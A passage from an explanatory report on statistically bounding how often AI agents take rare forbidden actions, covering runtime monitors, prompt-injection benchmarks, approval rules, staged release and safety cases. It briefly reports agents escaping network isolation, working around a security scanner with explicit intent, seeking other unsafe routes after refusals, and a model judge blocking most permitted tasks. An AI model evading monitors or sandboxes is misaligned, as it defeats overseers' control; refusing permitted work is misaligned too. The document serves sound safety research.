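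Their five general rules each require approval before a type of risky action, such as a payment or deletion. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and the harmful final step in 71.8% of the STAC attacks. But AgentDojo records no approvals, and STAC records very few, so the rules in effect flagged almost every risky action, and a keyword list would have done equally well. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

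Rules that depend on the run's history did better when the recordings contained the relevant facts. The payee rule described earlier raised fewer false alarms than the rule against all unapproved transfers but missed more attacks, though that comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs. Across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the payee rule raised 75 fewer false alarms than the broader rule. It could not have raised more, because it only exempts some transfers from the broader rule.

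In a replay of recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models, ContrAgent had a much lower false-positive rate, 0.8%, and would have cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. But Xiao and colleagues gave it each task's legitimate targets, taken partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A company doesn't have that information for requests it hasn't seen. The difference between the two studies is probably due more to the information the monitors had than to how their rules were written.

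In the STAC results, the first alarm came only at the final harmful call in 61.5% of the attacks and earlier in 11.8%. A monitor that couldn't hold the call would therefore have been too late to stop most of the attacks it detected.

### When the probability is zero

Ferrando proves a guarantee that holds for any agent, including one that attempts an unapproved deletion in every run. For the office agent, it requires four premises:

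1. Every deletion passes through the monitor, and nothing relevant changes between the check and the deletion.
2. The monitor has correct facts about the call and its approval.
3. The rule forbids everything the company wants to prevent.
4. The monitor applies the rule correctly, and both a refusal and a failure of the monitor block the call.

At the start of the run, the agent has deleted nothing, so it has not broken the rule. The monitor allows a call only if the rule will still hold afterwards, and a refused call changes nothing. The probability of an unapproved deletion is therefore exactly zero, however many calls the agent makes.

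In practice the company can't be certain of the premises. An unapproved deletion can happen only in a run where at least one of them fails. If q₁ to q₄ are the chances that each fails in a given run, then

p ≤ q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄.

The company therefore needs evidence that these four numbers add up to at most one in a billion. Knowing how rarely the agent attempts a violation could lower the bound only with further assumptions about how attempts and failures coincide.

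The four chances are also hard to estimate from repeated runs, because many failures persist from run to run. If the developer forgets that the agent can delete records from the command line, the first premise is false in every run. A 1% chance of such an oversight is a 1% chance that the whole deployment has an unguarded route, and the developer won't discover it by adding runs that don't use that route.

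The developer can make it easier to verify that every deletion passes through the monitor by putting the check in the database and removing the agent's other ways of reaching the data. The company can then check this by listing the accounts that can delete records. If each deletion requires a fresh approval, two copies of the agent running at the same time might both find the same approval unused and both delete the record. To prevent this, the monitor has to check the call and use up the approval in one indivisible step.

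Runtime monitors depend on correct facts. Ferrando built a small test in which an agent could send a report about an incident only after getting approval for that incident. With complete information, the monitors blocked all six improper reports and allowed both proper ones. When Ferrando hid the incident's identity from the approval monitor, it allowed one improper report because a different incident had been approved. When Ferrando hid the approvals, the monitor blocked both proper reports. The test shows how missing facts can cause a monitor to allow improper actions or block proper ones, but eight requests in an artificial test can't provide a failure rate.

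Runtime enforcement depends on having the right rule. A monitor that perfectly enforces "no unapproved deletions" will still let the agent overwrite every field with blanks. Using a model to write the rules adds another source of error. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and the agent's scores matched those with handwritten rules, although the generated rules contained some unnecessary checks. This test covered only one policy and one agent model.

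The premise that the monitor works has the strongest evidence. The algorithm in the monitoring program VeriMon has a computer-checked proof of correctness. On the STAC attacks, Kekatos and colleagues found that VeriMon and three other monitors flagged the same 347 cases. Testing a monitor is also fast. ContrAgent needs 0.16 milliseconds per call on a laptop, so it could process three billion calls in under six days, whereas three billion runs of the office agent would take decades. But such a test requires the correct answer for each call, and it doesn't show whether the monitor receives correct facts in use.

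The developer must also decide what happens when the monitor crashes or takes too long. A "fail-open" system lets the call through, so the guarantee no longer holds. A "fail-closed" system blocks the call, which preserves the guarantee but stops legitimate deletions until the monitor recovers.

### The cost in refused work

Xiao and colleagues measured this drawback on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven kinds of customer service. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks for each kind of service. In the table, permitted tasks are those the procedure allows, and forbidden tasks are those the agent should refuse.

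| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks with very little effect on permitted ones, while the model judge stopped most of the legitimate work. The remaining 2% were university tasks, where the benchmark's scoring couldn't distinguish a permitted change from a forbidden one. Most of the lost work was in healthcare, where the agent could have retried after a refusal but didn't. With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45% when the procedure was only in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

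These conditions are favourable because SOPBench defines each procedure in a precise structure that converts directly into rules. A company with an ambiguous policy would have to choose between rules that are too narrow and rules that are too broad. For example, the earlier rule against sending external email after reading a secret file is easy to enforce but would also block harmless replies to customers.

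Part of Agent-C's apparent gain in usefulness comes from how the researchers defined usefulness. They counted a run as a failure if it completed the task but broke a rule, so Agent-C could raise the score by making such runs compliant. A company that cared only about finished tasks might see a smaller gain or a loss. Even by the researchers' measure, AgentSpec, a rule-based system, did slightly better than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks. It completed 38.7% of them within the rules, compared with 35.8% for Agent-C, although only 79% of AgentSpec's runs followed the rules.

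Refusals can also lead the agent to try another unsafe action. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After the refusals, the agents had found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss of safe task completion the "verifier tax" and note that the evidence for it comes from a single study. Agent-C did better on the same benchmark, which suggests that the loss is not inevitable.

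## Combining the evidence into one claim about a deployment

Suppose the company has tested both the office agent and the monitor that checks its deletions, and now wants a single upper bound on the violation probability. Write a for the chance that a run contains an unapproved deletion attempt that reaches the monitor, and q for the chance that the monitor lets such an attempt through. The probability of a violation by this route is

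p = a × q.

The company runs the agent on 2,995 fresh tasks and sees no attempt. By the rule of three, a is at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. It then sends the monitor 2,995 unapproved deletion requests. The monitor blocks them all, so the same bound holds for q. Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 10%. The violation probability is therefore at most one in a million at 90% confidence. This took about 6,000 trials, whereas testing the whole system directly would take 2.3 million clean runs.

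The bound of one in a million is a little pessimistic. The two tests have at least a 5% chance of both coming out clean only if a + q is at most about 0.001, and the product is then largest when each is 0.0005. That gives a bound of one in four million at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the bound for milestone tests. The calculation below still starts from one in a million because that figure is simpler and easier to adjust.

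### Do the test attempts resemble real ones?

Multiplying a by q doesn't require the agent and the monitor to fail independently, because q is defined as the miss rate on the agent's own attempts. But the company hasn't measured that rate, because the agent made no attempts in testing and the company had to test the monitor on invented requests.

Suppose one real attempt in 20 relies on an approval that a manager has since withdrawn. The monitor doesn't check for withdrawals, so it always lets these attempts through, and none of the 2,995 invented requests included one. Then q is about 5%, and the bound on p rises from one in a million to 51 in a million. If the company knows nothing about how its requests compare with real attempts, it has to allow for a monitor that misses every real attempt. The bound on p is then the same as the bound on a, 1 in 1,000.

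Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, apply this caution in a monitor for tool-using agents. They bound each tool's failure rate with the Clopper-Pearson formula, then calculate an upper bound that holds regardless of how the failures depend on one another. In their example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with another and sends the result to an outside vendor. The first file has a 90% chance of being sensitive, the second has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is 27.2%. It rises to 30% in the worst case, where the tool fails only when the first file is sensitive and the second is not.

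The gap can be far larger when safeguards share a weakness, as the office agent and its reviewer did. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of running the same redaction tool twice on a file, which adds no protection because the second pass misses whatever the first missed. Their bounds assume that attackers can't bypass the monitor or influence when the tools fail.

### Correcting the bound, and the routes around the monitor

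The company also has to correct for its checker and for differences between testing and use. Suppose it can support three statements:

- The checker catches at least 90% of unapproved attempts.
- No task is more than ten times as common in use as in testing.
- No kind of attempt is more than five times as common among the agent's real attempts as among the requests sent to the monitor.

| Correction, added in turn | Bound on a | Bound on q | Violations per million runs |
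|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Checker sensitivity | 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Different tasks in use | 1 in 90 | 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| Different attempts in use | 1 in 90 | 1 in 200 | 56 |

The sensitivity doesn't affect q, because the testers already know that every request they sent was unapproved. If the 90% is a lower bound at 95% confidence, confidence in the whole result falls to 85%. Raising it back to 95% would take about 37% more trials in each test. The factors of ten and five are assumptions, and the confidence level doesn't account for errors in them.

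The table leaves out deletions that never reach the monitor, such as those made by a script with its own access to the database. If b is the chance of such a deletion in one run, then

p ≤ a × q + b.

The company's only evidence on b is the 2,995 clean runs, in which the database log covered every route. With the same corrections, b is at most 1 in 90, or about 11,000 per million runs, which is about 200 times the 56 per million from monitored attempts. The company can therefore claim a violation probability of at most 1.1%, the same bound it could have claimed without a monitor.

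Getting the bound on b down to 56 per million by testing would take about 600,000 clean runs. Letting only the monitor's account delete records and then auditing the permissions is more practical. If the company thinks there is a 1% chance that the audit missed a route, the expected contribution from b could be as high as 1% of 11,000 per million, or 110 per million, which is still about twice the monitored term. This figure mixes a belief with a confidence bound, so it isn't good enough to justify a release, but it suggests that a second audit would be more useful than further tests of the monitor.

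If the audit did rule out every other route, the company could feasibly show that it meets its limit of one in a billion. The number of agent runs times the number of monitor trials must be about 500 billion, so 15,000 runs and 33 million trials would be enough. A direct test with the same corrections would take 33 billion runs. Each monitor trial takes a fraction of a millisecond, but 33 million versions of a few requests that differ only in their record numbers would count as only a few trials.

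### Using what the company believed before testing

These bounds don't use anything the company knew before the tests. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of p seemed beforehand. Few people could defend a complete prior for an agent's violation probability, but conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial one, such as "we are 90% sure that p is at most one in ten billion". It then uses the worst result from all the priors that fit this statement.

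Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this problem for software in general, not for AI agents. Let θ be the belief that p is at most y, n the number of clean test runs, and N the number of runs in the deployment. In cases like the office agent's, the chance of a deployment with no violations is at least the smallest value, over all x above y, of

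[θ(1 − y)ⁿ⁺ᴺ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᴺ] / [θ(1 − y)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ].

The numerator is the chance that the test and the deployment are both clean, and the denominator is the chance of a clean test. The worst prior puts the probability θ of the favourable belief at y, the highest rate that belief allows, and the remaining probability, 1 − θ, at a single rate x.

The company wants a 99% chance of no violations in ten million runs. With y at one in ten billion, the formula gives these test lengths:

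| Prior belief that p is at most one in ten billion | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 39 million |
| 99% | 220,000 |
| 99.1% | None |

Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion would need 990 million clean test runs. In the 90% case, the worst value of x is about one in 41 million. At that rate, all 39 million test runs would have a 40% chance of being clean, but there would still be a 21% chance of at least one violation in customer use.

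An obvious objection is that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Raising the prior belief from 90% to 99% cuts the test from 39 million runs to 220,000, and at 99.1% the company needn't test. The method does at least require the company to state its belief, so a reviewer can challenge it and judge from its source whether it is reasonable.

Salako and Muhammad list successful operation in other environments, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process as possible sources of confidence. These apply poorly to a language model. A previous version's clean record is weak evidence about the next version, and nobody can analyse a model's weights the way engineers analyse a short control program. It is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence that a model attempts a deletion less than once in ten billion runs. A belief about enforcement is easier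 to defend. If the database rejects every unapproved deletion, a proof that the check works and an audit of the permissions could support high confidence that p is close to zero, whatever the model does.

Salako and Muhammad also warn that the method is conservative only for a particular claim and statistical model. The prior that is worst for predicting clean runs may not be the worst for bounding p. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, and they cite work by Salako and Zhao in which small departures from independence had a significant effect.

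### Releasing the agent in stages

Staged release uses early customers' runs as further evidence. Suppose the company starts with 3,000 clean test runs, makes each stage ten times as large as the one before, and stops at the first violation. The table shows what the company could claim with 95% confidence at the start of each stage if every run so far had been clean.

| Stage | Runs in the stage | Clean runs beforehand | Upper bound on p | Upper bound on expected violations in the stage |
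|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Pilot customers | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 7.5 |
| One region | 100,000 | 14,000 | 1 in 4,700 | 21 |
| A tenth of customers | 1 million | 114,000 | 1 in 38,000 | 26 |
| All customers | 10 million | 1.1 million | 1 in 370,000 | 27 |

If the company released the agent to everyone right after the 3,000 tests, the bound would be about 10,000 violations. Releasing in stages reduces the bound to 27, but the company wanted at most a 1% chance of even one violation. Smaller stages help only a little. If each stage were as large as everything before it combined, the bound would be three violations per stage, and reaching full release would take about twelve stages.

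The company can limit the damage further by stopping quickly. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job 2.5 hours later. If customers started a million office-agent runs a day, about 100,000 would begin in 2.5 hours. OpenAI has since built a control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. About 400 runs would begin in that time, not counting those that begin while people notice the problem and decide to stop.

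The bounds in the table apply to the next stage only if the tasks, tools and model stay the same. Customers may ask for tidying more often than staff do, and a new tool creates ways to delete things that weren't available in earlier runs. After a new model or a fix, the count of clean runs starts again from zero.

OpenAI's deployment stages deliberately change these conditions. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that models stay in isolated environments during research. In internal deployment they can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. External deployment adds many more users and kinds of task. Observing no forbidden actions at one stage therefore gives no statistical bound for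 the next. OpenAI instead requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move.

Limited release can still reveal problems that tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents that its earlier evaluations had not predicted. In one incident, the model worked around a security scanner in steps that each looked acceptable, and this aim was explicit in its reasoning. OpenAI then rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole trajectories.

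To test the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low-severity. Such replays are better than invented requests for estimating q because the attempts are the model's own. But they include only attempts that someone noticed, which are usually few. If the office agent's monitor blocked all 20 replayed attempts, the upper bound on q would still be 14%.

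### Safety cases and published numbers

A developer can record this argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, built to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The office agent's case would start with the claim that p is below one in a billion. Separate claims about a, q and b would support it, each with its own evidence and assumptions. A reviewer could then see that the claim about b depends on one permissions audit. Safety cases also list "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false.

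Engineers developed safety cases for industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which AI agents lack.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, draft a case with a numerical limit. It concerns a fictional robot maker, RobotCorp, that wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write product code. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months of use. Unacceptable harm means a death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. The case divides the limit as follows:

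- 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice
- 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes
- 1 in 40,000 for scheming, meaning that the agent covertly pursues its own objective

Adding these limits is safer than multiplying failure rates because the sum is valid even if the harms are related, as long as every harm falls into at least one category. But scheming could cause harm through the product code or through direct actions on RobotCorp's systems, and the division is unfinished because the draft assigns the full 1 in 40,000 to product code, leaving nothing for direct actions.

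The figures are also targets rather than findings. Barrett and colleagues list several open defeaters, including that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 figure or assessed confidence in it, and that the safeguards might all fail in the same way. They present the draft as support for a decision to fund more work, not to deploy the agent. Testing alone would be very unlikely to establish such a limit. If the agent made 100,000 runs in three months, a 1 in 40,000 chance of any harm from scheming would mean a chance of about one in four billion per run. Showing that would take 12 billion clean runs.

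Real developers' documents contain less of this arithmetic. The RobotCorp draft builds on a 2025 case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model lacked the abilities needed for scheming. According to Barrett and colleagues, that case left "severe harm" undefined, and its tests gave only weak support to the main claims. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. 日本時事新聞 reports figures from OpenAI's November document that measure how quickly the company can detect and stop misbehaviour, not how often it happens.

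It is unclear whether any safety case or system card from 2025 or 2026 states an upper bound on how often a real agent takes a rare action. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, are long, and one may contain such a bound. OpenAI's simulation study comes close, with a bound of about one in 35,000 on each new kind of misbehaviour, but it covers ChatGPT conversations rather than agents. Anthropic's 3.1% rate for reaching outside a sandbox does concern agents, but it comes from a stress test.

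A company that buys its model could use the supplier's safety case as one part of its own, but Barrett and colleagues say that frontier developers don't currently provide safety cases. The office agent's company would therefore have to run its own tests to bound *a*, and repeat them whenever the supplier updated the model.
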